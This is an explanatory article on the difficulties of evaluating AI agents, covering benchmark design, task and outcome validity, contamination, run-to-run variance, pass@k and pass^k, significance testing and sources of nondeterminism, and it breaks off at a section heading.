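# Why AI agents are hard to evaluate rigorously

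## What is measured when an AI agent is evaluated

An AI agent is a language model and the software that lets it act through tools over many steps. A chatbot asked about a crashing program replies with advice. An agent built on the same model can open the program's files, run the program, edit the code and test it again until the crash is gone. Companies now sell agents that repair software, handle customer requests and do research on the web.

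Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, define agent evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools in a feedback loop of many turns to solve complex problems. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with some way of deciding success. A benchmark produces one number, normally the percentage of tasks completed. People then use this number in research papers, product launches and purchasing decisions, nearly always beside the name of a model, which wrongly implies that the result depends on the model alone.

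### One task from start to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built from 2,294 real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a public report of a bug or a request for a feature, that the project's programmers later resolved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness. It gives an example of a good task from SymPy, a library for doing algebra by computer. A user passed the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to a function named kernS, expecting a mathematical expression back, but got an error message because the function tried to read a variable called kern before it had a value.

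The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the fix. Much of the work is finding the code that needs to change. The average codebase in SWE-bench has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, and the average human fix changes 33 lines.

From here the details vary between agents, but a successful attempt could go as follows. The model can only produce text, so it works through a program called the scaffold, which sends it the issue, instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to search for "kernS". The scaffold runs the search and puts the results into the model's next prompt. The model requests the file, writes a two-line script that reproduces the error, edits the function, runs the script again, gets the right expression and signals that it has finished. The scaffold shapes all of these steps. *What skills does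 SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold whose file viewer shows only 100 lines at a time and whose editing tool checks the code for errors.

The agent produces a patch, a list of the lines to change. The evaluators' software applies the patch to the code and runs tests that the agent never saw. Some of these tests failed before the human repair and passed after it. For the SymPy task, the test checks that kernS now turns the troublesome text into the expression 2*x/(x-1). Other tests passed both before and after the human repair, and they catch patches that fix the bug but break something else. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the agent gets no partial credit.

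That verdict depended on more than the model and the scaffold. The environment is the computer system, website or simulation in which the agent acts, here a machine with SymPy and a suitable version of Python. The grader is whatever decides success, here the hidden tests; for other tasks it may be a text match, a check of the final state, a person or another language model. The harness started the task, kept the log (the full record of messages, tool calls and results) and collected the score. The evaluation protocol is the set of choices that fix how a test is run: the scaffold and tools, the limits on time and cost, whether the agent may retry, the version of the grader, and the number of runs. A run is one pass through all the tasks with one attempt at each.

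The vocabulary is unsettled, which causes confusion. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use "harness" for the scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "agent harness" for the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the test.

Suppose the agent fails on kernS. The model may have been unable to work out the repair. But it is also possible that the search tool returned only the first twenty matches and the right file was the twenty-first, that the machine had the wrong version of Python, or that the protocol stopped the attempt after ten minutes when it needed twelve. Changing any of these could change the result even with the same model, so the score measures the combination of model, tools, environment and protocol. The survey *From Question Answering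 to Task Completion* (2026) concludes that a score is meaningful only alongside the configuration that produced it: model version, scaffold, tool permissions, retry and timeout rules, and environment.

Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same benchmark score in three ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress on the benchmark, and as a fact about the agent. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. Even that reading is not quite well defined, since the same agent may earn a different score with a tenth of the budget or a stricter grader.

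Two other frequently cited benchmarks use different versions of the same components. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store's management system. Its 812 tasks include finding out when the user last bought shampoo and deleting a particular scammer's reviews. The grader either compares the agent's answer with a reference answer or inspects the state of the site. In tau-bench, from the software company Sierra, the agent plays a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a rulebook to follow and a database it can consult and change. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, and the agent should refuse.

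### What a multiple-choice test does without

A multiple-choice exam for a language model requires far less set-up than an agent evaluation. It has one input, the question with its options; one output, a letter; and an answer key. In a common version, described in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), the model writes nothing, and the evaluator takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Set-up still matters, because the format of the prompt can change the result.

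Tools and environments can cause failures unrelated to the skill being tested. A model may find the correct fix but submit it in a format the editing tool doesn't accept. A website may block requests that come too fast. Files left over from one task may make the next one harder or easier. When a harness runs many tasks at once on a machine with too little memory, several can crash together, and evaluators have to decide whether to count a crash as a failure.

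Task length also affects success. An agent that had a 98 percent chance of getting each step right and could never recover from a mistake would complete a 50-step task only about 36 percent of the time (0.98^50). Real agents do notice and undo mistakes, so this figure is too low, but it shows how a small defect in a tool used at every step can make an otherwise capable system fail.

Success is also hard to recognise. Unlike a multiple-choice question, which has one right answer, a bug may have a dozen good repairs. The people who wrote the hidden tests had one of them in mind, so the tests may reject the others. A grader also cannot rely on what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

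The last difference is that an agent with a command line can search the machine its test runs on, and may find the answer if it is stored there. Ordinary exams of language models have no real counterpart to this, because a model that only picks a letter on multiple-choice questions has no way to open the answer key.

### From ability to success, and from success to a pass

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) sets out two conditions for a rigorous benchmark. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It fails if an agent can solve the task without the ability, or has the ability but cannot solve the task. *Outcome validity* holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. It fails if the grader passes a failed attempt or rejects a successful one.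 A score is evidence of ability only when both conditions hold.

A hypothetical example shows how the four cases differ. An evaluator wants to know whether an agent can reconcile accounts. The agent must search 400 invoices and a bank ledger for the one invoice the company paid twice, then write its number in a file. The correct answer is 417.

Task validity fails when an agent can succeed without the ability being tested. Suppose whoever prepared the folder left "(copy)" in the name of the duplicated invoice's file. An agent could get the correct number by listing the file names and picking the odd one out, without opening the ledger. The grader would be right to report success, but that success wouldn't show that the agent can do bookkeeping. Task validity also fails when an agent has the ability but cannot succeed, for example because the ledger is behind a password that nobody gave it.

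Outcome validity fails later, during grading. An agent may do the reconciliation correctly and write "Invoice 0417", but a grader that accepts only "417" will mark it wrong. If the evaluator then loosens the grader to accept any file that contains "417", an agent that has understood nothing can pass by listing all 400 invoice numbers.

It is tempting to hope that errors in opposite directions cancel out. They can, but only at one level of skill. Let *p* be the share of tasks an agent really completes, *a* the share of real successes that the grader rejects, and *b* the share of real failures that it accepts. Then

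score = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

With *a* and *b* both at 10 percent, an agent that completes half its tasks scores exactly 50, even though one verdict in ten is wrong. An agent that completes 90 percent scores 82, and one that completes 10 percent scores 18. The grader flatters the weak agent, marks down the strong one and shrinks the gap between them. And this is the mild case, since it assumes that the grader makes the same errors with every agent. An agent with a habit of correct but unusual solutions would suffer more rejections than its rivals, and the ranking itself could then be wrong. (Audits have turned up faults of both kinds in all three benchmarks above.)

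### Contamination, shortcuts and held-out sets

The file marked "(copy)" is a *shortcut*, a way to score on a task without the ability the task is meant to test. Shortcuts can be in the task, as this one is, or in the grader. They can also arise when the agent has encountered the test before.

*Contamination* is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. The kernS issue and its fix are on the public internet, as is everything else in SWE-bench. If a model was trained on public code, its training data may well include both the bug report and the fix, so a correct patch could reflect skill, memory or both. Brand and Denain therefore rate the benchmark's contamination risk as high.

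In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem that they consider much more serious for agents. Developers can build knowledge of the test into the scaffold without changing the model. Agent benchmarks tend to have only a few hundred tasks, so in principle a table of stored answers could score 100 percent on many of them. People would soon notice such a table, so the greater worry is gradual overfitting, which may be quite innocent. A team reads its agent's failures on the benchmark, adds an instruction that would have prevented each one, and after some months has an agent that is very good at those particular tasks.

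The classic defence is a *held-out set*, tasks that the benchmark's makers keep from developers so that nobody can fit an agent to them. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general the claim about an agent, the more the held-out tasks must differ from those the developers have seen. For an agent that solves one fixed type of problem, new problems of the same type are enough. If the claim is that an agent can book flights, the held-out set should include changed conditions, such as a booking site with a new layout. A claim about web browsing in general requires new kinds of task, and a claim to full generality requires entirely new domains. Held-out tasks still give faulty scores, though, if the tests that grade them are faulty.

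### Who reads the scores

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces draft guidance on benchmark evaluations for technical staff at companies that build or deploy AI and for outside testers. It also lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators, who only read the results. These readers want different information from a score, and a protocol that suits one can mislead another.

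Kapoor and colleagues' main distinction is between evaluation for researchers and evaluation for buyers. A researcher wants to know which change to a model's design or training data improved it. The measurement should therefore stay the same from year to year, and dollar cost is a poor fit because prices fall and large companies can run models more cheaply than small ones. It also makes sense to hold the scaffold fixed and change only the model. A buyer is choosing a whole product, including its scaffold, and needs to know today's price. Their example is NovelQA, a benchmark that gives a model an entire novel and then all the questions about it at once. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it can understate what a company would pay to run a chatbot for readers. The chatbot would get questions one at a time, and the company might have to pay to process the novel again for each.

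The engineers who build an agent use scores to check whether their latest change broke anything. El Filali and Bedar note that the direction of a score matters more to these engineers than its level. A flawed benchmark can therefore serve them fairly well as long as its flaws don't change. Investors read a score as a sign that a company is ahead of its rivals, but they can seldom rerun the test, and the company that reports the score often chose the protocol and gains from a high number. They need competing products tested under the same protocol, preferably by someone with no stake in the result.

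Safety teams worry about scores that are too low. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of how far its models could act on their own, under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. If unfair tests or a clumsy scaffold lower a model's score, the team may clear a model that becomes dangerous once somebody builds a better scaffold for it. A safety team therefore wants to measure close to the most a model can do with good tools and a generous budget, while a buyer wants to measure ordinary performance at an ordinary price. Giving an agent twenty attempts at each task and counting any success is a reasonable way to test whether a patient attacker could misuse the model, but the same score could badly mislead an airline whose customers will each deal with the agent once.

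## What statistics says about scores from a few runs

A language model picks its words partly at random, so an agent that tries the same task twice may solve it once and fail it once. Its benchmark score therefore varies from run to run, even when the agent and the benchmark stay the same. Most evaluators nonetheless run the benchmark once and publish the result. With a little probability theory, we can work out how far such a score is likely to be from the agent's long-run average, and how big a gap between two agents has to be before chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

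### Luck in the attempts and luck in the tasks

Let *p*ᵢ be the agent's chance of solving task *i* in one attempt. Each attempt is like tossing a weighted coin, and its result has a variance of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The variance is zero for a task the agent always or never solves and highest for one it solves half the time. Averaging over *m* runs divides the variance by *m*, and averaging over *N* tasks divides it by *N* as well.

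The choice of tasks is also partly luck. The benchmark's makers could have picked *N* other tasks of the same kind and ended up with a slightly easier or harder test. This contributes a variance of Var(*p*)/*N*, where Var(*p*) is the variance of the success chances across tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds the two contributions together:

variance of the score = Var(*p*)/*N* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*Nm*).

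E is the average over tasks. Extra runs raise *m*, which shrinks only the part due to luck in the attempts, whereas extra tasks shrink both parts.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and an agent's chance *p* of solving a task is 0.9 for 200 of them, 0.5 for 100 and 0.1 for the other 200. Its average score is 50 percent. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.122, and dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Roughly a third of runs will miss 50 by more than that. Var(*p*), the variance of *p* across tasks, is 0.128. Adding this to 0.122 before dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of about 2.2 points. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around 50, 1.96 standard errors each way, then runs from 45.6 to 54.4.

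Five runs bring the standard error down to 1.7 points. Unlimited runs would only bring it down to 1.6, and running a thousand tasks once each would bring it slightly lower. An evaluator with attempts to spare should therefore try every available task once before repeating any. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, consider a budget of 400 attempts when task difficulty varies much more than luck. Trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than trying 10 tasks 40 times each.

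Treating five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 separate tasks is a common mistake. In this example, it would give a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 1.7. Miller warns against it, and Mustahsan and colleagues print the incorrect formula a page before the correct one.

Miller also advises against trying to remove the luck by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Suppose that at temperature zero the agent always solved its 200 easy tasks and half of the middle hundred, and always failed the rest of the middle hundred and its 200 hard tasks. Every run would give the same score, but Var(*p*) would rise to 0.25. The standard error would still be 2.2 points, and extra runs could not reduce it. In practice, runs at temperature zero still differ, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

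For a claim about how well an agent does on a benchmark's own questions, the figure to quote for a single run is 1.6 points, which covers only luck in the attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving test whose questions are public, so only those questions matter. The larger figure, 2.2 points, is the right one for a claim about how well an agent repairs software in general.

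### At least one success, or all of them

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, which is what a safety team needs to know. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed, which matters more to an airline. Both are averages over tasks:

pass@k = E[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] and pass^k = E[*p*^*k*].

For the example agent and five attempts, these come to about 76 percent and 24 percent.

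| Tasks | Chance per attempt | At least one success in 5 | All 5 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 97% | 3% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 41% | under 0.1% |
| All 500 | 0.5 on average | 76% | 24% |

The calculation has to go task by task, because putting the 50 percent average straight into the formulas would give 97 and 3 percent, which is badly wrong. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when success chances vary across tasks, pass^k is at least as high as the average chance raised to the power *k*.

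Nobody knows the true chances, so evaluators estimate them from *n* attempts at each task, of which *c* succeeded. Plugging in the observed rate *c*/*n* gives pass@k values that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. The unbiased method counts combinations. If an agent solves a task in two of four attempts, there are six ways to choose two attempts from the four. One choice contains both failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6, where plugging in 0.5 would give 3/4. One choice contains both successes, so pass^2 is 1/6, where plugging in would give 1/4. In general, writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimates for a task are

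pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

*τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the customer-service benchmark, proposed pass^k for work in which customers need the same good result every time.

### How many runs it takes to detect a gain

Suppose a developer changes an agent's scaffold and wants to know whether the change helped. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score from run to run, and give the old and new versions *m* runs each. The difference between their averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*m*). To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. If the true gain δ were exactly that size, bad luck would push the observed difference under the bar half the time. For an 80 percent chance of clearing it, the usual target for what statisticians call power,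 the true gain has to be 0.84 standard deviations larger still. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/*m*) and solving for *m* gives

*m* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

Bjarnason and colleagues measured σ for several coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found a median of 1.5 points. At that σ, detecting a 5-point gain takes 2 runs of each version, a 2-point gain takes 9, and a 1-point gain takes 36. For the 1-point gain, the number ranges from 8 runs at the lowest σ they observed to 51 at the highest. The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Scores from 11 of their 12 set-ups passed a test for this, but with only ten runs per set-up, the test could easily miss departures from normality.

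If σ = 1.5 and each version is run once, the version that is truly 2 points better will score lower about 17 percent of the time. Even an observed lead of 4 points would not quite be statistically significant.

The formula needs an extra term when researchers test a method for building agents. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that automatically rewrite an agent's prompts, stored notes or scaffold. Each use of such a method produces a different agent, so they add the variance between those agents to σ². In nine papers about these methods, the new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and about 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In their simulation, one run per method on Terminal-Bench identified the best of four methods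 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents take different tests, one may win because its test was easier. Giving them the same tasks removes much of this problem, because tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other. Miller recommends analyzing the difference between the two agents' scores on each task. This lowers the variance of the comparison by 2Cov(*p*_A, *p*_B)/*N*, where the covariance measures how much the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents A and B.

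Take the example agent and a rival that happens to have the same chance as it does on every task. The standard error of the difference between them, in points, depends on the method:

| | One run each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing overall scores | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Comparing task by task | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Wang found a similar pattern with real models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Using overall scores from one run, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either comparing the models problem by problem or averaging over many runs cut this to 8 points, and doing both cut it to between 2 and 4. Comparing task by task needs no extra runs, but it needs evaluators to publish the result for each task.

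When each agent has been run only once, McNemar's test is the natural way to compare them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it to compare settings. The test counts only the tasks on which the two agents got different results. The example agent and its equally good rival would typically differ on about 122 of the 500 tasks. If one agent won 67 of these and the other 55, the winner's score would be 2.4 points higher. But a fair coin tossed 122 times gives a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

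Real competing agents don't find exactly the same tasks hard. If the correlation between their chances of success on each task were 0.8, the choice of tasks would leave a standard error of about 1.0 point in the comparison, however many times each agent was run. Nine runs each could still show which agent was better on these 500 tasks, but would usually not be enough to show that a 2-point lead would carry over to other bugs. In Miller's illustrative calculation, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions even with all the randomness in the attempts removed, and agent benchmarks are often smaller than that.

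### Reporting the best of several runs

All of this assumes that the evaluator reports an average, or a run chosen before anyone saw its score. A team with a product to sell might instead run the benchmark five times and publish the highest result. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.8 points in the example. The agent's 50 becomes 51.8 with no change to the agent. The best of ten runs would add about 2.4 points. (Pass@5 is much higher, at 76 percent, because it takes the best of five attempts separately for each task.)

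The same thing happens when a developer tries many versions of a system and reports the winner's score on the questions used to pick it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that trying more versions inflates the score more, so the difference between two such scores partly reflects how many versions each developer tried. A procedure that chose versions using some questions and scored them on others kept the error within 0.4 points.

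Because a leaderboard puts the highest score first, its top entry is probably good but probably also had some luck, even if every entrant is honest. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this luck inflates the top score by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark and re-ranking the entries. On SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 entries tied for the lead at 79.2 percent, they put the inflation at 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The study could not clearly separate the leading 13 entries. Keeping the test questions private would not reduce this inflation, since it comes from having a limited number of them. Lower places are uncertain too. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of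 the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Keeping the best attempt is sensible for someone who wants the work done. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the best of three attempts that followed the rules was reliably better than a single attempt. But three attempts were far too few to rank the agents. Comparing two agents by their three-run averages put the weaker one ahead in 28 to 44 percent of possible draws.

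### Small benchmarks and related tasks

The "1.96 standard errors" rule depends on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many independent results approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how the rule fails with few tasks. If an agent solves 19 of 20 tasks, the rule gives an interval from 85 to 105 percent. If the agent solves all 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100 percent, even though 20 successes don't rule out future failures.

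The intervals are also too narrow, which is harder to notice. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. They recommend the Wilson interval, an old formula for proportions, or a simple Bayesian calculation. For 20 successes out of 20, both give a range from about 84 to 100 percent.

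Tasks may also be related, which makes a benchmark effectively smaller than it looks. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and an agent that does well on some of a project's tasks will tend to do well on the others. To account for this, survey statisticians multiply the variance of the average score by a "design effect" of 1 + (*v* − 1)ρ, where *v* is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the share of the variance in task scores that lies between sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a median ρ of only 0.034 for SWE-bench Verified. Even so, 40 tasks drawn from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random.

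A small ρ matters more when each source supplies many tasks. With about 42 tasks per project, the design effect is 2.4. For a claim about software projects in general, the example's standard error would rise from 2.2 points to about 3.5. The actual increase would be somewhat larger because three projects supply most of the tasks.

### Separating hard tasks from an inconsistent agent

Two agents can both score 50 percent for very different reasons. One always solves the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task. Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the intraclass correlation, a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to judge whether a test gives stable results. In the notation used above, it is

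ICC = Var(*p*)/(Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]).

This ratio is 1 for the agent that always solves the same tasks and 0 for the agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task. For the example agent, it is 0.128/0.25, or about 0.51, so roughly half the variation in its results comes from differences between tasks and half from its inconsistency across runs.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times on each question they took from two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests general assistants, and FRAMES, which tests searching and combining documents. To limit the cost, they gave most agents only a random 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6 percent with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 with web search scored 44.2 percent with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 was more capable and more consistent.

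Their own figures, however, imply that GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o on a given question. The variance between questions was 0.019 for GPT-4o and 0.160 for GPT-5, which implies that the variance between attempts at the same question was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was consistent because it nearly always failed, and its ICC was low because its success rate hardly differed between questions. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success on every task would also have an ICC of zero, though most users would call it reliable. The ICC is useful for deciding how to divide a budget between tasks and repeats, but it can mislead as a measure of an agent's consistency unless the variance between attempts is reported with it, as Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend.

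### The objection that repeated runs cost too much

Running two agents nine times each on 500 tasks takes 9,000 attempts, and running them 36 times each takes 36,000. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of model output. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that the cost is a problem for university groups like theirs, but argue that badly informed decisions cost more in the long run. That may be true, but it does little to help groups that can't afford the runs.

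The number of runs a team has to pay for depends on what it wants to claim. A few runs are enough to show a large gain, and only a gain of a point or two requires dozens. One run is enough for an error bar, because the variance formula then reduces to *s*(1 − *s*)/*N*, where *s* is the score and *N* is the number of tasks. A team that can afford only one run can therefore report 50 percent, plus or minus 4.4 points, and treat a rival's 52 percent as a tie.

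Evaluators can also save money by deciding when to stop as results come in, if they fix the rule in advance. Someone who checks five times and stops at the first "significant" difference raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 percent to about 14. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) borrows a method from sequential testing that sets a stricter threshold at each check to control the overall error rate. Pilditch's software stops repeating a question once its estimate is precise enough. In nine trials with about 200 questions and ten planned attempts at each, it cut 57 to 97 percent of the attempts and changed the score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most, which is enough to hide a 2-point gain. Those trials used exam questions and writing exercises, so the savings on long agent tasks could be quite different.

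*EarlyEval* (2026) cuts the cost of each attempt by stopping it partway and predicting the result, partly from records of other agents. The prediction could be wrong for an agent that works in an unusual way.

A buyer who only wants to choose one agent from many can use successive halving, which tests every agent on a few tasks, drops the weaker half and spends the remaining budget on the others. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that this method met its selection target on SWE-bench for 6.55 percent of the cost of testing every agent in full. It also warns that stopping early can look cheap and harmless only because the benchmark could not distinguish the agents.

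## Experiments that repeat a run or change the set-up

Error bars depend on how much an agent's results vary between attempts, which researchers can measure directly by running the same agent many times without changing anything. Other experiments change only one part of the set-up, such as the scaffold or the memory of the test machine. Researchers need the unchanged repeats to interpret these experiments, because a three-point difference between two scaffolds is little evidence that the scaffold matters if two runs with the same scaffold also differ by three points.

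### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, making 60,000 attempts in total. The models were Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model; DeepSWE-preview, the same model after extra training on coding; and Devstral-2, a larger model from Mistral that was also trained for coding agents. The researchers wrote one scaffold, nano-agent, so that none of the models could have been trained with it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features and was used for DeepSWE-preview's extra training.

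The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent. A developer who got the lowest of these scores before editing the scaffold and the highest afterwards could report a five-point gain from an edit that had no effect. That would be very unlikely, though. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs picked at random differ by about 1.7 points on average.

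The table gives the average score and the run-to-run standard deviation for each combination. "Usual" is the temperature that each model's developers suggest.

| Model | nano-agent, usual | nano-agent, zero | R2E-Gym, usual | R2E-Gym, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
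| Devstral-2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

An average can hide how often an agent solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 (success on all five attempts) of 15.5 percent. The difference between the last two figures implies that five attempts would include both a success and a failure on about 37 percent of the tasks. Devstral-2 on nano-agent was more consistent, with 63.5, 76.2 and 49.1 percent on the same measures, but about 27 percent of its tasks would still give mixed results.

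### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

In the experiment, there was no sign that setting the temperature to zero made results more repeatable. At that setting, a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. Yet the standard deviation was higher at temperature zero than at the usual temperature in four of the six pairs, and the same in the other two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this doesn't show that temperature zero makes results vary more. DeepSWE-preview also scored lower at temperature zero, by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other.

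The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, each small number is rounded away and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A language model does an enormous number of these additions to work out the probability of each possible next token.

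Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size may lead the software to add the numbers in a different order. In an analysis quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, the company Thinking Machines Lab calls this the main reason for the problem, because the batch size varies with the load on the server. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. This usually makes no difference, but if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order.

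Hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and reports that outputs differed between them even though the most probable token was always chosen. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation in the probabilities. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that instead keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size, but runs about 34 percent slower on average. Someone who runs a model on their own machines can choose to accept that slowdown, but someone who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have the choice.

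A small difference between two runs of an agent has many chances to grow, because each token the agent writes becomes part of the input for everything after it. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, two logs of the same task typically first differed at the fifth token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. Both points are very early in logs that run to thousands of tokens.

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example in which the task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites. In two attempts at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. One attempt continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code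 and solved the task.

The example is a good illustration, but we can't tell from a single pair of logs whether the choice of verb decided the outcome, since the two attempts also differed in many later places. The researchers expect the effect to grow as tasks get longer, but they did not test this. In a pass-or-fail score, the effect can grow only until two attempts at a task are effectively independent, like two tosses of the same coin. Beyond that point, further differences between their logs cannot make the score any noisier.

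### One task, 52 times

In their flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used a single task and repeated it many more times. The agent has to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The starting program scores 0.7148.

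Researchers paired three scaffolds with two models and gave each of the six pairings 52 attempts, with the same data, prompt, budget and type of machine. Every attempt that followed the rules improved on the starting program. But the average scores of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095, less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 between attempts by a typical pairing. The researchers estimated that it would take between 39 and 113 attempts with each scaffold to show that two of them really differ on a given model.

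They then swapped one of the models for a larger one from the same family. The average score rose by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, so the improvement was almost certainly real. But if each model were run only once, the smaller one would win 28 percent of the time. The larger model also cost about fifteen times as much at list prices. Its advantage was more than twice as large with one scaffold as with either of the others, though they noticed this pattern only after seeing the data.

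A benchmark averages over hundreds of tasks, which removes much of the noise that dominates a single task, so these results don't show that benchmark scores are mostly luck. The researchers say their study doesn't judge benchmarks of this kind. It is more relevant to a company that tries two agents on one of its own jobs and buys the one that does better.

### Consistency as one part of reliability

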